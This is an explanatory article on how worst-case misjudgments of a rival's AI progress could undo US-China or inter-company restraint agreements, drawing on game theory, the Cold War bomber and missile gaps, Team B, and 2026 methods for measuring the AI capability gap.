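# Misjudging a rival's AI progress: how worst-case estimates can break agreements to hold back

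## How a wrong belief about a rival can end restraint

A restraint agreement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a formal or tacit understanding in which rival states or companies slow, cap or pause some AI development on condition that the others do so too. Each holds back only while it thinks the others are holding back, so the agreement depends on how well each side can judge the rest, usually from poor evidence. A misperception, meaning a mistaken belief about a rival's capabilities, aims or conduct, can lead one side to defect (break or leave the agreement, openly or in secret) even when every party would have preferred to keep it. Such mistakes predate AI. In the 1950s, for instance, US estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles were far too high.

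### Why anyone would slow down only if rivals did

The argument for slowing AI development is mostly that it would allow more time for safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers spend it on that research.

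Everyone shares that benefit, including rivals who never slowed, but whoever did slow bears the burden. In a June 2026 post, Anthropic reasoned that a company that stops alone loses ground technically and commercially, and a competitor builds the dangerous system anyway, according to a commentary from Fudan University. Anthropic also warned that if a slowdown simply lets the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could end up less safe, in a passage that appears in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. A month later, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on each company and each country not to slow by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing together.

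The main national rivals are the United States and China. The United States has led for years, but China is catching up quickly despite US-led limits on its access to advanced chips, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The leading American developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and the leading Chinese ones include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. An American company might trust its domestic competitors and still find it hard to slow down, because the White House does not want to lose its edge over China (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

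It can even be unclear whether an agreement exists. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with its proposals. Within a week, four paying subscribers had sued, alleging that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). If outsiders can take public statements for a binding deal, the companies may also disagree about what they promised.

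As of early December 2026, no published agreement limits the pace of AI development in the United States or China. The two governments have agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They have also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Restraint among American companies is voluntary. In September, six of them signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and Anthropic has taken some further steps alone.

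### Two games that look alike from outside

Game theorists represent such a choice with a table of payoffs, numbers that show how much each side values each outcome. The numbers below come from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), a laboratory test of the political scientist Andrew Kydd's model. "Hold back" and "race" replace the paper's "cooperate" and "defect". Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

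| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this assurance game, often called a stag hunt, each side likes joint restraint best. If A expects B to hold back, A gets 2 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it holds back. If A expects B to race, A gets −1 by holding back and 0 by racing, so it races. B reasons the same way, so joint restraint and joint racing are both stable.

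A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose both sides are holding back and A comes to believe, wrongly, that B is about to race. Neither side's preferences have changed and B is still holding back, but A now expects to do better by racing. With these payoffs, that happens once A thinks B is more likely than not to race. B sees A racing and races too. Each side's payoff falls from 2 to 0 because of a belief that was false when A formed it.

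A may want to race even if it trusts B's intentions. If A thinks B distrusts it, A will expect B to race out of fear and will want to race too. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this kind of fear with an armed homeowner and an armed burglar who meet, where each may shoot only because he expects the other to.

The prisoner's dilemma differs in one respect. Each side now likes racing alone better than joint restraint.

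| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back. A therefore does best by racing whatever B does, and so does B in turn. This conflict is real, and in a single round even perfect intelligence about the rival would not remove it. Information matters again if the two meet repeatedly, because each can then threaten to punish cheating later, and the threat works only if cheating is detected. The agreement then depends on deterrence, and each side is still tempted to break it.

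Real rivals do not know which table describes their situation. In Kydd's model, each side knows its own preferences but must guess the other's. A side that prefers joint restraint may face a rival that also prefers it, or one that would exploit it. Against the second kind, the only stable outcome is that both race. Kydd defines "trust" as the probability a side assigns to facing the first kind.

Which table fits AI is open to argument, and public statements are limited evidence. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. This fits either game, since holding back alone is the worst outcome in both. The games differ in what a side would do if it knew its rival was holding back. The company leaders who endorsed a slower pace in September implied that they would hold back too, though they risked little by saying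 so.

The signs are more mixed between governments. At the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi urged safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Even advocates of slowing attach conditions about who leads. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full stop, arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A side that would accept restraint only while ahead doesn't fit well in either table, because an agreement that freezes the leader's advantage is worth less to the side behind. The assurance game plausibly describes some of these relationships, but this is an assumption, and a less certain one for the two governments than for the companies.

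### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the wider problem a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and prompt it to respond. John Herz and Herbert Butterfield developed the idea around 1950, and Robert Jervis wrote the classic account of it in the 1970s. The worry goes back at least to Thucydides, who thought Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens had made war inevitable.

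*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) treats the security dilemma as an assurance game in which each player is either "normal", with the preferences in the first table, or "bad", in which case it always takes the hostile action. If either player thinks it likely enough that the other is bad, both take the hostile action, even if both are actually normal. This result doesn't depend on whether the probability is accurate, so an unfounded fear that both sides know about has the same effect in the model as a justified one.

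Chip policy may be an example from AI. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips, and supporters of the policy defend it on security grounds. ABC News reported that Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance. A more self-reliant China would be harder for Washington to hold back. China may well want its own chips anyway, so this doesn't prove that the US restrictions caused its push for self-reliance. But each government can cite the other's precautions as a reason for its own.

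### What a side can get wrong

The tables don't show where a false belief comes from. A side can be wrong about its rival's abilities, goals, or current actions, and each error affects the choice differently.

A wrong belief about B's capabilities changes how much A thinks it would lose by holding back alone. Suppose A believes that B is close to a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let B impose its will on everyone else. A would then rate holding back alone far below −1. If A rated it at −10, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that B would hold back too before restraint was worth the risk, even if it thought well of B's intentions. Estimates of capabilities also go out of date quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July 2026 and ninth by the middle of September. An official who remembered only the July ranking would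 have overestimated the model's standing.

A side that misjudges its rival's aims will use the wrong payoff table, because it mistakes a rival that wants joint restraint for one that would exploit it, or the reverse. The public record often supports both readings. Chinese leaders have urged faster development and have also spoken of the need to control its risks, so an American analyst could build a case for either reading. A Chinese analyst could also read Amodei's programme either way, since it combines safety coordination with China and firm export controls against it.

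A side can be wrong about its rival's conduct, meaning whether the rival is keeping the agreement now. Seen from above, a new data centre that will serve existing customers may look like preparation for a forbidden training run. A side that makes this mistake can defect even if it has judged the rival's abilities and aims correctly. A side can also miss real cheating and go on holding back alone.

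Acemoglu and Wolitzky use different categories. They define "mistrust" as uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and "misperception" as imperfect observation of its actions, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning. Their third category, "misunderstanding", is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived or how much it trusts. One of their examples is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans thought was consistent with the status quo but China saw as a significant escalation. Misunderstanding matters for restraint because a side has no reason to explain itself if it doesn't know that its rival has misread it.

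### From error to defection

A mistaken estimate does no harm unless someone passes it on, and it has to go through several people before it can break an agreement. Suppose two countries have agreed not to train any AI model above a set amount of compute, the chips and processing time that training uses, and both are complying.

1. Analysts in country A make an estimate. They can see some construction, some chip purchases and the models that B chooses to release, and they have to infer the rest. Their honest answer is that B is between two and twelve months behind and is probably keeping to the cap.

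2. An alarming version displaces the others. By the time the estimate reaches A's leaders, it has become "two months behind, and possibly cheating". Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Two months is a worst-case estimate, a statement of what B could achieve if everything went its way, and somebody along the line has taken it for a forecast.

3. A planning rule turns the estimate into action. One such rule is to prepare for the worst that the rival might do. Yoder and Haynes attribute a strong form of it to a school of thought called offensive realism, which holds that states must act as if they were certain of others' hostility, however unlikely that hostility may be. In the assurance game this rule always recommends racing, because it compares only the worst result of holding back (−1) with the worst result of racing (0). Applied strictly, it would make even a reassuring estimate irrelevant.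 A looser version gives way only when the estimate is frightening enough, which is why the second step matters. Country A starts a large training run in secret.

4. Country B reacts. It detects the run, which unlike its own supposed cheating is real, concludes that A never meant to comply, and starts one too.

Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in the years before 1914, later described something like the last step. He argued that each side had taken the other's arms purchases for hostile acts, and that this drove the arms race on. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) raised a related objection to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front while setting an example on safety. Mowshowitz objected that racing in this way leads others to race too, whatever good the example does.

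Once B has started its own run, analysts in both countries have what looks like proof that they were right. Both countries are now in the bottom right-hand cell, where each gets 0. That cell is the same in both tables, so an observer who arrived at this point could not tell from the racing alone whether the two countries had wanted different things all along or had started with a mistake.

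## US estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, and what the errors caused

In the 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in weapons that could reach the United States. They feared a "bomber gap" from 1955 and a "missile gap" from 1957, when the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Neither gap existed. The US government has since declassified many of its National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the formal joint judgments of its intelligence agencies, so historians can compare the forecasts with what the Soviet Union built.

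Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reviews the estimates from the 1940s to the 1980s. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints an internal CIA history of the missile gap with year-by-year counts of Soviet launchers. The table draws on both.

| Soviet weapon | US forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800 (forecasts of 1955 to 1957) | never more than about 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
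| Tanker aircraft | 850 by 1959 (forecast of 1954) | about 70 |
| ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | up to 500 (forecast of December 1957) | 4 |
| ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 (forecast of February 1960) | 4 |
| ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 350–450 (forecast of February 1960) | 91 |

### The bomber gap

At an air show in Moscow in July 1955, American military attachés counted 28 of a new Soviet bomber that the United States called the Bison. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, describes how Air Force intelligence turned that count into a forecast. Its analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many Bisons as they flew. To estimate how many more the Moscow factory could make, they took its floor space from captured German aerial photographs, assumed two shifts of workers, and applied a "learning curve" based on how much faster American aircraft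 makers got with practice. They also assumed a second factory, which the Soviets had not built. They forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American planners happened to think that the Soviets would need about that many to destroy the main targets in the United States, so the forecast looked right.

The Air Force had assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. A small CIA group that studied the Soviet economy found the flaw in this assumption by reading the aircraft's tail numbers. It saw numbers ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but never in 15 to 19. The gap suggested that the factory built the planes in batches of five, and so produced half as many. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh its other information.

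Accounts differ on what ended the dispute. Garthoff credits CIA analysis of the aircraft factories, helped by photographs from the U-2 spy plane, with deflating the bomber gap by 1958. Kaplan, who relied largely on interviews for this episode, credits the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. In his account, both camps could then agree that Moscow had switched from bombers to missiles, and Air Force intelligence kept its figure of 500 but applied it to missiles.

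### The missile gap

Before 1957, US agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. After the Soviet missile test and Sputnik, they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and forecast up to 500 missiles a few years later. Garthoff says the 500 were expected by mid-1961. A 1968 talking paper in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) gives a date between mid-1960 and mid-1961, and Kaplan gives the end of 1961 or 1962. The forecast was too high on any of these dates, because the Soviet Union had only 38 launchers in the middle of 1962.

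The agencies soon disagreed among themselves. In June 1961 they could not even agree on how many launchers the Soviet Union had that month. These were their figures, according to the internal history that Bird and Bird reprint:

| Who made the estimate (June 1961) | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| Main text of the NIE | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
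| State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The Air Force also predicted 1,450 launchers by the middle of 1966, a number the Soviet Union reached in 1971. The Army and Navy came closest, but that doesn't prove their analysts were better. Both competed with the Air Force for money, and a low estimate of Soviet missiles weakened the Air Force's case for a bigger budget. Naval intelligence also had a poor record. Its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. An official reading the estimates in 1960 had some reason to distrust the low figures as well as the high ones.

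The sources disagree about how far the CIA shared the Air Force's error. Garthoff presents an August 1960 forecast of up to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963 as the general view. In the internal history, 700 was the Air Force's figure, while the CIA's director preferred 400 and the Army and Navy 200. This version is probably right, because it lists each agency's position separately. Even so, the CIA's figure was more than four times the actual number.

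The United States was actually ahead in ICBMs. It had an operational ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By 1961 the United States had about forty.

### Why the forecasts were so high

American analysts had very little evidence, because the Soviet Union severely restricted foreigners' travel and, for most of the 1950s, Western agencies had no spy with access to the missile programme. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the NIEs, admitted in February 1961 that the evidence on missile production and deployment was fragmentary. In a briefing note in the CIA file, he wrote that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the weapon was too important for them to refuse.

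The analysts also had to decide how to interpret a lack of evidence. In 1960 a joint working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of work on that scale. But spy planes had not covered most of the country, so the analysts concluded that the missiles might still be there. Some officers in Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries. More searching could hardly refute that claim, because the officers could treat each empty site as a sign of good concealment.

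Another cause was that analysts forecast what the Soviets could build, while officials compared the result with what the United States planned to build. The Arms Control Association notes that the Defense Department did not give Congress a forecast of what the Soviets would probably do until January 1960. Some senators found the change suspicious, and Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a hearing that month, demanded to know why officials had made it. The new method was sounder, but it removed only part of the error. The probable number of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was still at least 140, while the actual number was four. Garthoff adds that estimators deliberately leaned towards the worst case because they thought an overestimate would lead only to some unneeded precautions.

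The missile tests were ambiguous too. By the summer of 1958 the United States had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, and a long pause followed. The CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical trouble. The Air Force argued that the Soviets had solved their problems and were already deploying the missile. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that built America's Atlas ICBM, told the CIA's director that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so his staff must be missing some. A panel of outside experts met in August 1959, when the total had reached 25, and concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace. The panel still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

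The missile, which the United States called the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was huge, needed elaborate launch facilities and could not be kept fueled for long. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy a handful and wait for a better model. The continued tests misled American analysts because the SS-6 worked well as a rocket, and the analysts assumed that a country with a working ICBM would want hundreds.

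Americans also assumed that Soviet planners shared their priorities. The US Air Force refuelled its bombers in flight to reach distant targets, so estimators expected hundreds of Soviet tankers, although the Soviet air force had no experience of aerial refuelling. The same assumption made other forecasts far too low. American estimators cared most about weapons that could cross oceans and thought of Europe and Asia as secondary theatres, but Soviet leaders had NATO forces and American nuclear weapons close to their borders. US agencies expected the Soviet force of medium bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. In 1960 they expected about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles by the following summer, with no growth after that, but the total reached 709.

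Largely the same analysts made these underestimates and the missile gap estimates, in the same years. Halving every American estimate to correct for overestimation would have made these underestimates worse.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also bluffing. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association. But US analysts later judged the troop total he published in 1960 to be substantially correct. AI may make this kind of bluff easier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a country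 can fake AI advances fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily chasing abilities that nobody has.

### How photographs corrected the numbers

U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956 and photographed the ICBM test range in August 1957, but they did not reach most of the places where missiles might be. President Eisenhower also halted the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because the Soviets protested and partly because some in the administration hoped to negotiate arms control. The halt delayed evidence that might have calmed the fear. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 whose targets included Plesetsk, the northern base where the few real missiles were, and the overflights ended.

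The first successful flight of the Corona satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, Bird and Bird report. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered much more ground, which mattered because analysts could rule out a large hidden force only by looking nearly everywhere. By the summer of 1961 they could see that many suspected sites had no missiles and that others were at an early stage of construction.

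Other evidence also suggested that the Soviets had few ICBMs. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. Analysts had also worked out that a new type of missile had exploded at the test range in October 1960, which suggested that the Soviets were moving on from the SS-6. In September 1961 a new NIE cut the estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. That was still too high, and the Air Force still dissented.

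British analysts consistently made more accurate ICBM forecasts from very similar raw intelligence but different assumptions, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the American error. But their estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles were poor for most of the period, so they did not understand Soviet forces better overall.

### How much of the American buildup the errors caused

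The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the American ICBM programme of these years a mistaken sprint and argues that it hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The 1968 talking paper in the CIA file says the estimators' forecasts contributed to the missile-gap crisis but did not cause it. It blames the surge in Soviet missile and space achievements, together with public comparisons of the two countries' programmes. The CIA was judging its own work. Still, Sputnik and the first ICBM test were real, and the United States would probably have responded to them even with perfect estimates of how many missiles would follow.

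Eisenhower was not persuaded by the new alarm about Soviet missiles. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and learned that much of it had rested on a factory the Soviets never built. According to Kaplan, this made him more confident in resisting the missile alarm. His political opponents were less doubtful. John F. Kennedy, running for president, said on television in October 1960 that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

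The timing also suggests that the errors were only one cause of the US buildup. The agencies corrected their figures in September 1961, but by Garthoff's count the United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers to its long-range nuclear forces from 1963 to 1967. The abandoned estimates cannot fully explain weapons that arrived years later, although some programmes probably continued because the earlier alarm had brought them money and supporters. The overestimates most likely made the buildup faster and larger, but nobody has shown by how much.

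The estimates may also have helped produce the threat they described. Garthoff faults the estimators for treating Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans might partly have been a response to American weapons. Garthoff argues that once the United States had decided on more than 1,000 ICBMs, analysts should have expected Moscow to want a comparable force. By 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,371 ICBM launchers.

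No agreement limited bombers or missiles in the 1950s, so neither side could break one. The episode shows that a false estimate can encourage a country to build more weapons. It leaves open whether the same error would make that country abandon a restraint agreement, because leaving would have its own drawbacks and the agreement may provide better information.

### Wohlstetter's objections

Albert Wohlstetter was a strategist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. His widely read article of January 1959, "The Delicate Balance of Terror", argued that the important measure was how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack, not how many missiles each side had. Bombers parked on a limited number of bases could be vulnerable even if the United States had more weapons overall.

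This was a serious argument, but it depended on how many missiles the Soviets had. The Air Force's figures of August 1960 implied that the Soviet Union could damage most American bomber bases by mid-1961, and the CIA's figures implied that it could do so by the end of that year. The Army's and Navy's figures implied that it could threaten only cities in 1961. Kaplan recounts that RAND saw only the Air Force's numbers after 1958. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 missiles, because they did not know that other agencies expected about 50.

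In the 1970s Wohlstetter argued that for years after the missile gap, the United States had underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. He was challenging the view, which many people had drawn from the gap, that it habitually exaggerated Soviet forces. Garthoff, who did not side with the alarmists, gives figures that support Wohlstetter. In 1963 US agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by 1969, but the actual number was 858. A year later they forecast the same range for mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371. Even the Air Force expected no more than 900. The estimators had assumed that a few hundred well-protected missiles would satisfy a country that wanted only to deter attack.

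American agencies did not always overestimate Soviet forces, and a rule of always discounting alarming forecasts would have failed in the 1960s. The errors in that decade were mainly about future forces. After 1961 the agencies generally counted existing launchers well, because satellites could photograph them, but photographs could not show how many more launchers Soviet leaders would decide to build.

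### Team B and the "window of vulnerability"

Because the forecasts of the 1960s were too low, the growth of Soviet forces came as a surprise, which helped to cause the next alarm. By then the two countries had an arms control agreement, the first from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries began fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target.

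Some members of the president's intelligence advisory board thought the NIEs were too complacent about this. They proposed giving the same secret data to outside critics and asking them for a rival estimate. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976, and the panel became known as Team B. Its members argued that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and somebody quickly leaked the gist of their conclusions to the press.

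Team B expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It predicted a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It also treated US intelligence's lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as a reason for more worry, which repeated the reasoning about missiles in barns. Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He was a former estimator and so hardly neutral, but the bomber count does not depend on his judgment.

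The greatest worry was the "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when a Soviet first strike might destroy nearly all the American missiles in underground silos. The danger depended heavily on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, measured by the radius within which half the warheads land. A warhead's ability to destroy a hardened silo falls roughly with the square of that radius, so a modest error in estimating the radius has a large effect. US analysts estimated it at 220 to 280 metres for the upgraded Soviet missiles of the late 1970s.

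Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked US estimates of Soviet missile accuracy against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. Soviet planners put the missiles' error radius at 350 to 400 metres. At 250 metres, a warhead would have about two and a half times the effect on a silo that it has at 400. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles with a radius of 220 metres until 1988. In 1981, US agencies had estimated that an attack with two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of America's main missile force, rising to 90 percent by the middle of the decade. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the level the agencies claimed for 1981.

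Soviet silos were also much weaker than Americans thought. The US estimated that they could withstand a blast pressure of 5,000 pounds per square inch, and some estimates were 15,000 or more. According to Kataev's papers, the strongest could withstand 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. The error made an American counterattack look less effective than it would have been.

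Podvig also argues that Soviet leaders wanted a force that could retaliate after an attack. They spent heavily on mobile missiles, early-warning radars and electronics that could survive nuclear radiation, and they dropped a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. This evidence fits a defensive purpose well, but it is weaker than the technical data, because a country that wants its missiles to survive may also hope to strike first. Podvig attributes the buildup mainly to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry. If that is right, American restraint might have slowed the buildup less than Garthoff's account suggests.

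The effect on arms control is easier to see here than in the 1950s. Critics of the next treaty, SALT II, argued that it preserved a dangerous Soviet advantage in large land-based missiles. After a Soviet first strike, they said, an American president could retaliate only against cities, and the Soviets would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return, so the president might not retaliate at all. The critics gave little weight to American submarines and bombers, which could have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by themselves. President Carter signed SALT II in 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

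The overestimates were only partly to blame. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 had badly damaged the treaty's prospects, and many of its critics had opposed the whole policy of easing tensions. But critics could use the supposed window as a technical argument against the treaty, and it also helped to justify a new generation of American missiles. This is a closer example than the missile gap of a false estimate undermining restraint, although the estimate reduced support for a new treaty rather than leading either side to cheat on an existing one.

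The treaty's failure then raised the estimates. US forecasts of Soviet warheads were often close when analysts assumed that SALT limits would hold, but they rose once analysts assumed that the limits no longer applied. In 1981 and 1982, analysts predicted about 10,000 warheads on Soviet ICBMs by 1988, while Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500. A limit that both sides expect to last can narrow the range of threats that seem plausible, and losing it makes worst-case estimates easier to defend.

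The case for a "window of vulnerability" weakened in stages. In 1983 a presidential commission pointed out that American submarines and bombers would survive an attack on the missile silos, as a National Intelligence Estimate had noted ten years earlier. US agencies also revised their accuracy figures for Soviet missiles and later moved the predicted date of danger to the early 1990s. Meanwhile, Soviet intelligence had begun an extraordinary watch in 1981 for signs of a surprise American or NATO nuclear attack, and Soviet fear of one peaked in late 1983.

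### The feared German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the earlier US programme to build an atomic bomb, raises the question of whether a sprint can be mistaken and still reasonable. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build the bomb, among them Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The Americans did not know this, and their project went ahead. In 1944 it took about 0.4 percent of US economic output.

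The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that better intelligence could have freed those resources, delayed nuclear weapons and slowed the Soviet bomb, which benefited from secrets stolen from the American project. Einstein and Szilard later regretted their part. But the article holds that the scientists were right to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. They had nothing like the low Army and Navy forecasts available to American leaders in 1960, and waiting for better evidence might have meant facing a nuclear-armed Hitler.

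## How a rival's AI progress is estimated, and how far the estimates disagree

Analysts of AI have much better evidence than the American missile analysts of 1960, who had never examined a Soviet missile. Anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese AI models, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even so, estimates published in 2026 of the capability gap, meaning how far one side's AI is behind the other's, ranged from a few weeks to as much as ten months.

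### How a test score becomes a number of months

Testers score a model by how many tasks it solves in a fixed set, called a benchmark. To convert the score into a time gap, most analysts find the first rival model that scored at least as high and count the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for models whose weights anyone can download, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, scored 337 on the index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

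By 3 December Raschka put the gap at 93 days. It had grown by one day each day because no open-weight model better than Kimi had appeared, and it will shrink suddenly when one does. An official who checks just before a release will see a much larger gap than one who checks just after it.

Analysts can also start from the difference in scores and ask how long the leaders took to gain that many points. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models had been 8 points, or four months, behind on average since January. That implies about two points a month. But OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, which implies about one point a month. Kimi K2.6, released in April, was six points below GPT-5.4 Pro, so it was three months behind at the faster rate and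 six at the slower one. Using the same scores but counting back to an earlier model that scored higher than Kimi K2.6 gives at least five months, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a higher score in November 2025.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap. The errors for different models are probably somewhat correlated, so the difference between two models is known more precisely than either score.

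The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model solves half the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which lets it compare models evaluated on different tests. On its published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

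CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800 points and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. At that difference, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times V4 Pro's, so it should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

### Five answers for one model

DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro gave a much smaller gap, putting it level with American models about two months old, according to CAISI. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, looked back at another Artificial Analysis index and found a gap of 2.2 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested only skills useful for cyberattacks.

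| Who tested DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tasks | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | benchmarks it selected | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | general index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | simulated attack on a company network | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
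| CAISI | five fields, some tests private | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro solved 97 percent of the problems on one mathematics benchmark and GPT-5.5 solved all of them, so the benchmark could show almost no gap between them. V4 Pro solved 32 percent of a set of hard cybersecurity challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. An index that includes many nearly solved benchmarks will make the two models look close.

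Long tasks tend to widen the gap because mistakes accumulate. In the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would finish about 72 percent of attempts, while one that manages 95 percent would finish about 19 percent. UK AISI still treats its long simulations as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer simulations.

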